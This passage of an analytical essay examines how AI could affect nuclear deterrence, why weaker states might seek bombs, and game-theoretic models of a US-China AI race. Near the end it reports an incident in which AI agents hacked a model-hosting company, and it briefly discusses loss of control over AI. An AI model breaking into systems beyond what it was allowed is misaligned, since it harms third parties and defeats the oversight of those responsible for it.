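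His easiest case is a surprise attack in peacetime, when most missile trucks are in their garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. Missiles fired from submarines near the victim's coast could arrive in under ten minutes, before its leaders had time to assess the warning and order a reply. He thinks only the United States and China have the money and the AI industry to attempt this. The AI would have to do most of the design and office work, but it wouldn't have to be superintelligent.

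Pimpale's cost figures don't support a tenfold saving very well. He uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48% of their money on research and development and 21 or 22% on administration and sales. Even if AI made both free, the companies would still spend the other 31 to 51%, mainly on materials and production. For a tenfold saving, they would also have to cut that remainder by between two-thirds and four-fifths. Pimpale replies that production includes office work too, and that many parts are expensive mainly because their makers spread the cost of testing and design over few sales. But a country ordering 100,000 interceptors would already spread those costs over many units, so AI would save less on each one.

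A tenfold saving would also cut the cost of his interceptor only from $10 million to $1 million, the price of the missile. In his example of a decisive advantage, the cost falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. The rival could still add cheap decoys, and some of its other responses, such as netting and tunnels, need little advanced technology.

Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) raise a different worry in *AI and International Security*. They imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster than it does now, so that the ten years to 2040 would bring a century of progress at today's pace. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, sensing technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the time that submarine retired.

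This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues make no prediction about dates. A century of research might not produce a way to hear a quiet submarine across an ocean, since seawater weakens and distorts sound however good the software is. Someone would also have to build and install the sensors, sometimes in waters a rival patrols. But relying on countermeasures would still be risky in this scenario, because navies take decades to replace submarines. A country that could make a century's progress in ten years might find a rival's submarines before the rival could build something better.

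Fearon's argument is more persuasive for the next decade or so, particularly for Russia's large and varied arsenal. It is weaker if one country keeps a long lead and can quickly turn new designs into equipment. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast AI progress could open temporary "windows of vulnerability", but they expect testing, bureaucracy and political caution to slow the leader down as well. The outcome depends mostly on whether the leader can field new weapons faster than its rival can hide its existing ones or build more, and better software alone won't determine that.

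### If deterrence survives, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the outcome of the AI race depends mostly on whether nuclear deterrence survives. If it does, the winner won't rule the world, because a rival could still destroy its cities. If AI breaks deterrence, one country might become the only effective nuclear power and could annex territory or demand tribute. Other countries would take great risks to prevent that.

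Even if its rivals' nuclear deterrents survived, the country leading in AI would still have a good deal of power. Goldstein and Salib expect it to win more proxy wars, because countries don't credibly threaten nuclear war over minor interests. If the United States fell behind, it could still deter an invasion of its own territory but perhaps not Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. Fearon compares war between countries without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but they still can't make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

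An arsenal can become partly vulnerable. Most academic specialists think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% would devastate the attacker. American policymakers have long seen some value in limiting the damage, because they consider losing two cities very different from losing twenty. If AI improved the odds of a successful first strike without guaranteeing success, a government that already expected nuclear war might strike first to reduce its losses. Fearon also thinks the main danger would come from mutual fear in a crisis rather than from a planned attack in peacetime.

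Deterrence could also fail for only some countries. An American AI lead might threaten North Korea's roughly 60 warheads while leaving Russia's thousands secure. North Korea would then have the most reason to expand its arsenal or prepare to use it early. A country without nuclear weapons might doubt that a small first arsenal would protect it.

### How threatened governments respond

Building more weapons is the simplest response. In the example above, doubling the launchers from 100 to 200 raises the chance that at least one survives from 63% to 87%. Adding submarines or dummy missiles might do as much for less money. But a rival can't be sure the new weapons are only for retaliation, so it may build more of its own.

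A country can also plan to launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. This protects missiles in silos, but leaders may act on a false alarm. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be an error. AI might detect real launches sooner, but developers would have to train it largely on simulated attacks. People might also trust it too readily, making them less likely than Petrov to question a false alarm.

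Letting more commanders launch weapons makes it harder for an enemy to prevent retaliation by killing the leaders. It also increases the chance that someone fires without permission or by mistake. Goldstein and Salib warn that frightened governments might go further and build "dead hand" systems that fire unless somebody regularly tells them not to. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control of launch decisions, but the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* points out that they haven't agreed on what that control means.

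*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* links the risks a country will take with AI in its nuclear systems to its confidence that it can retaliate. A confident country has little reason to take chances. A country that doubts its arsenal would survive an attack may automate more of its warning and launch procedures, even if the technology isn't ready. An AI lead that made China or Russia feel exposed could therefore leave the leading country in more danger, because its rival would be more likely to launch by mistake.

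AI could also reassure nuclear-armed states. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*, by Chesnut, Ditter and colleagues, found that AI might make nuclear forces easier to protect and give leaders more time to decide.

### Whether China is already responding

The timing of China's nuclear build-up suggests that AI is not driving it. Commercial satellite images revealed about 300 new missile silos in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. SIPRI's estimate of China's warheads rose from about 350 in January 2021 to about 600 in January 2025, then by only about 20 in the following year, when AI was advancing quickly. There is no sign of a surge in response to AI, though one year's estimate is weak evidence because warhead production depends on decisions that governments make years earlier.

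American missile defences, accurate conventional missiles and better satellites are more likely causes of China's nuclear build-up than AI, as are the possibility of a war over Taiwan and the desire for great-power status. The Chinese government says it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum its security requires. If fear of a disarming strike did drive much of the build-up, China might respond to AI in the same way, because AI could improve all of those American capabilities. The build-up doesn't show that AI has had this effect yet.

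Governments could also act out of fear of an AI system that doesn't work. Karl Mueller, in a paper included by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI, regardless of what it can actually do. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that systems able to find missile submarines reliably could weaken a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate. A false claim, such as an exaggerated report about a new submarine-hunting system, might have the same effect.

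Some preparations for a disarming strike would be easy to see. A rival could watch the United States launch thousands of satellites or interceptors and have years to respond. But Winter-Levy points out that the rival might not notice if the United States got much better at analysing the data it already collects. The rival's military planners would have to guess how much American analysis had improved, and they would probably assume the worst.

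## Nuclear weapons as the weaker state's answer to a rival's AI

A country without nuclear weapons may fear a rival's AI-enabled drones, cyberattacks and weapons factories, and want a bomb because its own army could no longer defend it. Governments have relied on nuclear weapons to make up for weaker conventional forces since the 1950s.

### When weaker armies turned to the bomb

In February 1952 NATO members agreed to raise 96 divisions within about two years, to face a Soviet army of about 175. They soon found this too expensive. President Eisenhower preferred nuclear weapons, which cost much less than soldiers, and in December 1954 the alliance adopted plans that assumed it would use them early in a war. By the early 1970s the United States kept about 7,000 nuclear warheads in Europe. This expanded an existing arsenal rather than spreading weapons to new states, but Britain and France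 also built their own bombs, partly because they doubted that the United States would risk its cities for theirs. In 1961 French president Charles de Gaulle asked President Kennedy whether he would be ready to trade New York for Paris.

Pakistan sought nuclear weapons after losing a war to India. In December 1971 India's army helped East Pakistan break away as Bangladesh. Pakistan lost more than half its population, and India held some 90,000 prisoners. In January 1972 Pakistan's new leader, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's scientists and told them he wanted a bomb. India's nuclear test in 1974 made the work more urgent.

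North Korea had begun its nuclear programme by about 1980, but its position became much worse around 1990, when it lost Soviet aid and its conventional forces fell further behind the South's. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, notes that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's. He argues that before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Now its bombs make an invasion very unlikely, however rich its enemies become.

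Nuclear weapons do not protect a country from every kind of attack. In May 2025 Indian missiles hit several Pakistani air bases, although Pakistan has about as many warheads as India. A weaker state's nuclear weapons are also dangerous because its leaders may feel they have to use them early. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes AI-run simulations in which one side tended to use nuclear weapons first when it was about to lose a regional war, well before the state was near collapse. Simulations are weak evidence about real leaders, but NATO's 1954 plans followed much the same logic.

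### Countries that held back

Most countries with stronger enemies have not built nuclear weapons. Egypt lost the Sinai peninsula to Israel in six days in 1967, and already suspected that Israel was building a bomb. Its own nuclear programme was small, and the Soviet Union would not sell it a bomb. Egypt instead rebuilt its army, fought Israel again in 1973 and got the Sinai back through a peace treaty in 1979, which also brought it American aid. It ratified the NPT in 1981.

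Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia has since invaded it twice. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine needed either nuclear weapons or membership in an alliance such as NATO, but he soon clarified that it was not building a bomb. Ukraine has experienced nuclear engineers but no enrichment or reprocessing plant. A weapons programme would take years and could lose Ukraine the Western arms it needs to keep fighting. South Korea and Taiwan made a similar calculation when they dropped their programmes under American pressure.

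Conventional weakness alone is therefore a poor guide to which states will build a bomb. Pakistan and North Korea also lacked an ally they trusted to defend them, and their leaders were willing to accept years of sanctions and hardship. A government that feared a rival's AI would probably take the same risk only under similar conditions.

### The case for starting early

The argument for a pre-emptive weapons programme assumes that AI will be good enough to win a conventional war but not to prevent nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this "subnuclear dominance". A bomb would then be more useful than it is today, because it would be one of the few weapons the leading country could not match or block. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington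 has little leverage over Moscow on issues that matter enough to Russia. An AI boom might make the economic gap far larger without giving Washington more leverage on those issues.

If AI could also destroy a small arsenal, the bomb would lose much of its value. Pimpale thinks a country with a large enough lead could make disarming strikes realistic by the mid-2030s. If he is right, a government that started now might finish its first bombs only a few years before they became vulnerable. If Fearon is right that countermeasures will keep working, the bombs would protect that government for much longer.

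The weaker country also has to start before its rival's lead is obvious. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, China would probably have time to notice and respond. China already has nuclear weapons, so it has ways to respond quickly, but a country starting from nothing would need years just to make its fissile material. By the time it was sure it needed a bomb, its rival might be strong enough to stop it.

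Past programmes give a rough idea of how long a government would need to build a bomb. The fast AI forecast is 2027, the year by which Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, expects AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work. The slow forecast is 2047, the year by which the 2023 survey of experts gave strong AI even odds of arriving. According to Rendall and colleagues, more than half the participants in that survey gave at least even odds that technology would then advance more than ten times faster within five years. Allowing five years after each forecast date for AI to change the military balance gives 2032 and 2052. The table shows the latest year in which a country could start and still have a bomb by each of those dates if it worked at the speed of each past programme.

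| Programme | Serious work began | First bomb | Years | Latest start for 2032 | Latest start for 2052 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | August 1942 | July 1945 | 3 | 2029 | 2049 |
| Soviet Union | August 1945 | August 1949 | 4 | 2028 | 2048 |
| France | December 1954 | February 1960 | 5 | 2027 | 2047 |
| China | January 1955 | October 1964 | 10 | 2022 | 2042 |
| Pakistan | January 1972 | Mid-1980s | About 13 | 2019 | 2039 |
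| North Korea | About 1980 | October 2006 | About 26 | 2006 | 2026 |

Under the fast forecast, a country as quick as France would have to start in 2027, and one as slow as Pakistan is already too late. Under the slow forecast, even a country as slow as Pakistan could wait more than ten years before starting. The start dates of past programmes are partly a matter of judgement, since most grew out of earlier research, and North Korea froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002. The two fastest programmes are also poor guides, because the superpowers that ran them spent enormous sums and did not have to hide from inspectors.

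The five-year allowance could be too short. Fearon expects long delays between when an AI thinks of a weapon and when an army can use it, which would also give the weaker country more time.

The deadline matters much less to a country that already has nuclear latency, because it can put off the decision for years and still hope to finish in time. The timing argument therefore gives most governments a better reason to build an enrichment or reprocessing plant than to build a bomb. Such plants are legal under the NPT if inspectors can monitor them, and they are useful even if the AI forecasts are wrong. But a country that waits until the last moment may have to rush to build a bomb while its enemies watch, and the attacks on Iran show that latency can itself provoke a strike.

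### Whether cheap weapons could defend a small country

AI might help a weaker country defend itself without nuclear weapons. The January 2026 RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues) examines whether AI will favour quantity or quality, hiding or finding, central or local command, and attack or defence in cyberspace. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report concludes that large numbers of cheap weapons may beat small numbers of excellent ones.

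The example relies on Lanchester's square law, an old formula for battles of attrition that measures a force's strength as the quality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If 300 advanced jets are each nine times as deadly as a cheap drone, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000. A force of 950 drones has a strength of 950², or 902,500, so it wins. China's crewed J-20 jet costs an estimated 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter. At that price, a country could buy three times as many robotic fighters for about 64% of the cost, which would cancel out a ninefold advantage in quality.

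This would help a small country only if its rival kept buying expensive weapons. Burdette and colleagues advise even the US military, the strongest in the world, to make more use of large numbers and deception. If a rival does so, the square law works against the small country, because a force with twice as many similar drones has four times the strength. If AI makes factories much more productive, the leading country should also find it easiest to build the larger force.

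Recent wars show that small countries can still benefit from drones and AI. Scharre (2026) argues that these technologies are helping smaller states and armed groups fight more effectively than their size would suggest, and he cites the American conflict with Iran. Fearon also guesses that AI will favour defence on land, since attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors and weapons can find them. He notes that drones helped Ukraine hold off Russia, but also helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh.

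A state that wins on the battlefield may still fail to keep control of the country it defeats. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had unquestioned technological superiority over its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. But those enemies took about two decades to win and suffered terrible losses, so few governments would choose to rely on such resistance if they thought a bomb could prevent the invasion.

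### Would allies still trust American protection?

An American lead in AI could strengthen extended deterrence. Allies have always had to ask whether the United States would accept attacks on its own cities to defend theirs. According to Winter-Levy, those who favour limiting the damage from a nuclear war think that the ability to do so also makes American threats more credible, and AI could improve that ability. Better conventional forces might also let the United States defend an ally without using nuclear weapons.

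Goldstein and Salib expect the loser of the AI race to be much less able to use force abroad. If the United States fell behind, its allies would therefore have more reason to doubt its promise to defend them. Japan and South Korea depend on American forces crossing the Pacific to help them. They could find that nobody was sure the American nuclear arsenal protected them, even though it still protected the United States itself.

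Allies might also lose protection if the United States won the race to superintelligence. An essay from Forethought, a research group, describes a scenario in which superintelligence gives the United States as much as 99% of the world's output. A country that rich might no longer think its allies were worth the risk of a nuclear war. The essay advises Britain, Japan, South Korea and others to use their influence while the United States still needs them to compete with China, and to maintain their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Britain and France could follow the second recommendation, but Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons.

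### Catching a programme, or buying it off

A state that leads in AI might discover a new nuclear weapons programme sooner and punish it more effectively. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) describes how American car insurers use phone apps to tell from driving habits whether a parent or a teenager is driving. He thinks AI can combine data in a similar way to track submarines, missiles and groups of leaders. An intelligence agency could presumably follow nuclear scientists too. The risk of being caught and punished could deter a government from building a bomb, or persuade it to start before the surveillance improves.

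The leader could also offer access to AI in return for restraint. Brundage proposes making access to advanced chips, chip-design tools and large cloud computers depend on following AI safety rules. The supplier might be able to switch off the chips remotely if a country broke the rules. Governments could also make access depend on a promise not to build nuclear weapons, much as the NPT linked that promise to civilian nuclear technology. This would be a serious offer if AI became as valuable as the fast forecasts suggest, because a country cut off from it could fall behind in nearly every industry.

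But a country that accepted the offer would depend on the supplier to keep its word. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls this kind of alignment a bet that one superpower will stay willing and able to provide access. The Forethought essay suggests that allies could protect themselves by demanding kill switches on American data centres, though Washington seems unlikely to agree. A bomb would be expensive and risky to get, but a foreign government could not cut it off the way it could cut off access to AI.

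Reassurance could also reduce the demand for a bomb. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its models' specifications, the documents that set out how an AI should behave. Forethought has a similar idea and recognises its main weakness, which is that other countries would have to check that the Americans could not retrain the AI, turn it off or build a stronger one without the restriction. A government that feared invasion would be unlikely to rely on such a promise alone.

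### Seoul, Tokyo, Warsaw and Riyadh

Support for a bomb is strongest in South Korea, where about 76% of respondents to a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons. North Korea's arsenal and doubts about American protection explain much of this. Support tends to fall when pollsters mention sanctions or damage to the alliance, and President Lee Jae-myung has said South Korea will stay in the NPT. But his government has moved closer to nuclear latency. In November 2025 the United States said it would support a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, and approved South Korea's plan for nuclear-powered submarines.

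Japan is technically much closer to being able to build nuclear weapons but much less willing to do so. At the end of 2024 it had about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it stored in Britain and France, and it has spent decades building a large reprocessing plant at Rokkasho. In December 2025 an official in the prime minister's office told reporters that Japan should have nuclear weapons. The government quickly repeated its policy of not possessing them, making them or allowing them into the country. The official's remark was unusual because the subject has been close to taboo since Hiroshima.

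In March 2025 Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament that the country should look at options related to nuclear weapons. He was responding to Russia's war in Ukraine and doubts about Trump's commitment to NATO. The Polish debate has mostly been about sharing American or French protection. Poland would be slow to build its own bomb because it has no enrichment or reprocessing plant and does not expect its first nuclear power station to start up until the mid-2030s.

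Saudi Arabia's crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, said in 2018 and again in 2023 that his country would need a nuclear bomb if Iran got one. In January 2025 his energy minister said the kingdom planned to enrich uranium. That September it signed a defence pact with Pakistan, whose defence minister suggested that the pact covered nuclear weapons, then backed away from the claim. In November, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the United States and Saudi Arabia announced an AI partnership and said they had completed talks on civil nuclear cooperation. The visit put both technologies into one set of negotiations, though the public announcements did not make access to AI chips conditional on giving up enrichment.

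Threats from North Korea, China, Russia and Iran, along with doubts about American promises, are enough to explain these debates in South Korea, Japan, Poland and Saudi Arabia without AI. The claim that a rival's AI would drive a country to build a bomb is therefore an inference, drawn mainly from how countries such as Pakistan reacted to other kinds of military weakness. It also fits the four countries having these debates rather badly. North Korea, Russia and Iran are behind the United States in AI, so American progress should make South Korea, Poland and Saudi Arabia safer as long as they can count on American help. Japan has more reason to worry because its main rival is China.

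The argument applies best to a country that has the United States or China as an enemy and no nuclear-armed ally it can count on. Iran and Taiwan are examples. Taiwan's defence treaty with the United States ended in 1980, and official American policy has since left open whether the United States would defend the island. But China has long indicated that it might attack if Taiwan acquired nuclear weapons, so starting a programme could provoke the invasion it was meant to prevent.

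## The race between the United States and China as a strategic game

A country deciding whether it needs a bomb before strong AI arrives has to guess how soon the United States and China will build it. The timing depends largely on whether the two race, speeding up and giving safety less attention in order to finish first. They might race even if both would prefer a slower pace, because each fears what the other will do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain when this happens.

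### A worked example

In a simple model with invented payoffs, each government can either race or slow down. A government that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. Winning earns 10 points and losing subtracts 10. If both slow down, each gets 3. If there is a disaster, such as losing control of the AI, each loses 100.

In a hypothetical example, the risk of disaster is 2% if one government races and 5% if both do. If China slows down, the United States gets a payoff of 3 by slowing down too and 8 by racing (10 for winning minus 2 for the risk of disaster). If China races, the United States gets −12 by slowing down and −5 by racing. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both governments race and get −5 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down.

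If the risks rise to 8% and 15%, racing against a rival that slows down brings only 2, so slowing down becomes the best reply. But if the rival races, racing is still better, at −15 compared with −18. Each government would then keep to a slower pace if it could be sure the other would too, so their problem is trust and verification.

| Disaster risk with one racer | Disaster risk with two | Slow, rival slows | Race, rival slows | Slow, rival races | Race, rival races |
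|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 5% | 3 | 8 | −12 | −5 |
| 8% | 15% | 3 | 2 | −18 | −15 |
| 5% | 20% | 3 | 5 | −15 | −20 |
| 8% | 20% | 3 | 2 | −18 | −20 |

With these payoffs, a government prefers not to race alone if doing so carries a risk above 7%, and prefers not to join a race if joining adds more than 10 percentage points of risk. If the risk is 5% with one racer and 20% with two, each government wants to race only if the other doesn't, so each has a reason to commit first and dare the other to follow. If the risk with one racer is 8% instead, each slows down whatever the other does.

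A difference of a few percentage points can therefore change the structure of the game, and nobody can measure the risk of an AI disaster that precisely. The two governments may also disagree about the risk, and one optimistic government is enough to start a race that the other would have avoided. If Washington believes the risks are 2% and 5% while Beijing believes they are 8% and 15%, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best reply is to race too.

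### RAND's version

The RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) analyses a similar game in general terms. Two countries choose at the same time between an ordinary pace of development and an accelerated one that gives safety less priority. The country that develops AGI first receives A. The other receives B, which is also positive because a country can benefit from AGI it did not invent. If only one country accelerates, the slower one still has a probability x, less than a half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger of accidents, misuse or war. The table gives the first country's average payoff.

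| | Rival keeps an ordinary pace | Rival accelerates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary pace | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerated | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so the country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than the shared cost c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, there are two stable outcomes, one in which both countries keep an ordinary pace and one in which both accelerate. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%, the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 3 would deter a country from accelerating alone but a cost of 1 would not.

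This model assumes that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A government that sees its rival accelerating adds no danger by joining in, so its best response is always to race too. The assumption is a strong one. If a second reckless project would add a lot of risk, as in the last two rows of the worked example, a government might do better to hold back even when its rival is racing.

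Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose repeatedly until AGI arrives, earning money from lesser AI progress in the meantime. This makes cooperation more likely, because each country can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates even once. If the earnings are the same at either pace, cooperation holds as long as c is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B) multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the current round. With a shared cost of 1 and a gain of 2 from accelerating, that chance must stay below 50%. An agreement could therefore work while AGI is some way off but collapse as it gets close.

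A round in this game lasts as long as it takes one side to notice that the other has cheated, so good verification helps sustain an agreement by shortening the rounds. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year and inspectors would spot a breach within a year, the agreement in this example holds. But if a country could hide its breach for ten years, the chance that AGI would arrive before the breach was discovered is about 65%, and the country does better by cheating.

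Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is far off, cooperation can last if the two countries earn more in the meantime by both going slowly than by both racing. It is unclear whether they would, because racing means spending more on chips and staff, but companies that release better models sooner also have more to sell.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, is gloomier. In its basic game, the United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new "wonder weapons", pre-emptive strikes or repeated play makes matters worse. Abraham and colleagues reach the opposite, more hopeful result for repeated play, though they also say that repetition doesn't help if both sides know which round is the last. Neither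 would cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the start.

Root finds room for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous AI, and misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. The RAND papers thus reach the same conclusion, that fear of a shared disaster could make restraint possible, but they can't show how much the two governments fear one.

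### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the usual premises for racing, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it, but argues that they are reasons not to race. A Chinese government that knew this would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might use force to stop it. The United States could avoid this danger in three ways, none of them promising. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would not be racing. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time for safety.

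They also argue that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage only if it arrived very suddenly, since rivals could keep up with slow progress. But a sudden leap would leave researchers the least time to learn how to control it. And if an AI could defeat a great power's armed forces, losing control of it would threaten the country that built it as much as anyone else.

They add that whoever controlled such an AI could seize power at home, so an American victory might destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. This gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it is weaker evidence that governments will avoid one, because the officials who decide whether to race may expect to control the AI themselves.

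Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, the same kind of game as the worked example at 8% and 15%. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a government should cooperate if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will too, which supports their view that verification could be far from perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. In that worked example, a government would have to be more than 75% sure that its rival would slow down too before doing so itself.

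The required level of trust depends on how much a government loses by slowing down alone compared with how much it gains by not racing against a rival that has slowed down. The paper's claim that this level falls as the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual racing widens isn't quite right, because the gap in the worked example is twice as wide as in the paper's, 18 compared with 9, but the worked example doesn't require less trust. The loss in the worked example is 3 and the gain is 1. If the risk of disaster were 30% with one racer and 37% with two, the gain would rise to 23 and a 12% chance of cooperation would be enough. Weak verification is therefore enough only if both governments think that even one country racing is extremely dangerous.

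Katzke and Futerman also expect superintelligence projects to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, which would avoid the "dead zone" that Vaynman and Volpe describe. This is doubtful because the companies closest to superintelligence train their most advanced models to sell them. A project to build superintelligence might look much like work on the next commercial chatbot until late in its development.

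In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs as the racers see them, which are 4 for racing alone, 3 for slowing together, 2 for racing together and 0 for slowing alone. They lower the payoff for racing together to 1 because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because even the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a government still does better by racing if its rival races, and equally well if its rival slows, so a cautious government would probably race anyway.

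Their better argument is that a government's choice affects its rival's. A government that races may convince its rival that racing is the only way to be safe, and so start the contest it feared. A payoff table leaves this out because it shows the best response to each choice the rival might make, but not how a government could influence that choice.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in a race: a rival might win, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control of AI. They use these dangers to answer Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should build a "healthy lead" and use part of it to work on safety. They argue that his plan would work only if China did not attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and then either accepted American terms or lost a war whose damage was bearable. The plan would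 also require a US government that cares about safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

A government could do what Aschenbrenner wanted only if it knew how large its lead was. Otherwise, it would be tempted to keep the whole lead as insurance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed worse.

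### Speed as a remedy and as a danger

Sarah Kreps, who worked with Fuhrmann on the studies of attacks on nuclear plants, argues that accelerating AGI development could make the world more stable. In her paper for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she says a faster and more open race would shorten the dangerous period in which governments don't know what AI can do or who is ahead.

Governments have good reason to fear that period. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of AI's abilities are often inaccurate. Two countries could look at the same evidence, each believe it was the stronger one, and go to war.

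Kreps's argument depends on how much risk a faster pace adds. As a rough calculation, if doubt about AI carries a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 9.6% over ten years and 4.9% over five. Halving the period would therefore be worth it only if the faster pace added less than 4.7 percentage points of other risks. In the first version of the worked example, two racers add 5 points, which cancels the benefit. Racing might also raise the yearly risk of war while it lasted.

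Openness would reduce the doubt more than speed would, but a country that publishes its methods helps its rival catch up. Countries in a race therefore have a strong reason to keep their best work secret. Even the arrival of AGI would not settle the matter, because governments would then worry about the next system.

Miles Brundage gives the opposite warning in the same collection, in "Unbridled AI competition invites disaster". He argues that competitive pressure leads developers to loosen their restraints. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that speed can also make AI less safe in another way. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI, and to use it to help with safety research, before the next one replaces it.

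Supporters of racing reply that slower development would also delay safety research, because researchers need advanced models to study. This is a fair point about technical research, but not about laws or agreements between governments, which take time to negotiate however good the models are. Solving the technical problem of alignment would also remove only one of the five kinds of catastrophe that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list. The others include preventive war and the deliberate misuse of an AI that does exactly what its owner wants.

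AI systems already break rules in ways their developers did not intend. Rendall and colleagues cite, among other evidence, the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This evidence supports Brundage's fear that control is difficult, but it doesn't show that rivalry with China was to blame. OpenAI also competes with other American companies, which would still be in a hurry if China stopped. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide what their companies do, so their model leaves out competition between companies. It also leaves out other countries, although a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, and the least careful project could cause a disaster for all the others.

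### What coming first is worth

The reward for racing may be smaller than governments think. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House, argues that the first country to use AGI in war would gain less than people expect. Armies avoid being predictable, so even an AGI that always chose the best available gamble would sometimes lose. Germany's conquest of France in 1940, for example, depended on a clever deception but also on a gamble that could have left its army surrounded.

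The advantage from faster decisions is also limited. A new weapon that works well becomes the enemy's main target, and the army using it needs a steady supply of replacements. In Ukraine, both sides have responded to drones with jamming and netting. Weisiger adds that armies could get many of the benefits of speed from AI well short of AGI, so reaching AGI would change less than the earlier advances.

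If governments believed him, the game would change. If winning the race is worth only 4 and losing costs 4, a government's best reply to a rival that slows down is to slow down too, even at disaster risks of 2% and 5%. If winning is worth only 2 and losing costs 2, slowing down is best whatever the rival does.

Weisiger's argument is mostly about war, but AGI could also bring a large economic lead. He also assumes, as Fearon does about nuclear arsenals, that countermeasures will keep up with new weapons, which is less likely if the leading country's AI does most of the inventing. He admits that his conclusions help only if political leaders share them, since exaggerated claims about AGI could still cause a race.

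His argument is strongest if coming first brings too little to be worth the danger, while Katzke and Futerman's is strongest if it brings total dominance, since trying for that could provoke a war. Governments are most likely to race for an advantage large enough to want but not so large that a rival would fight to prevent it.

The advantage may also be short-lived. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would let its owner dominate a rival only one step behind. The leader might need to be fifteen steps ahead, and rivals have several ways to keep the gap smaller than that. They can steal a model's weights. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies reach only the second or third level on a five-level scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand the best-funded government spies. Rivals can also train their own models on the leading model's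 answers, a method called distillation, and catching up is generally cheaper than going first.

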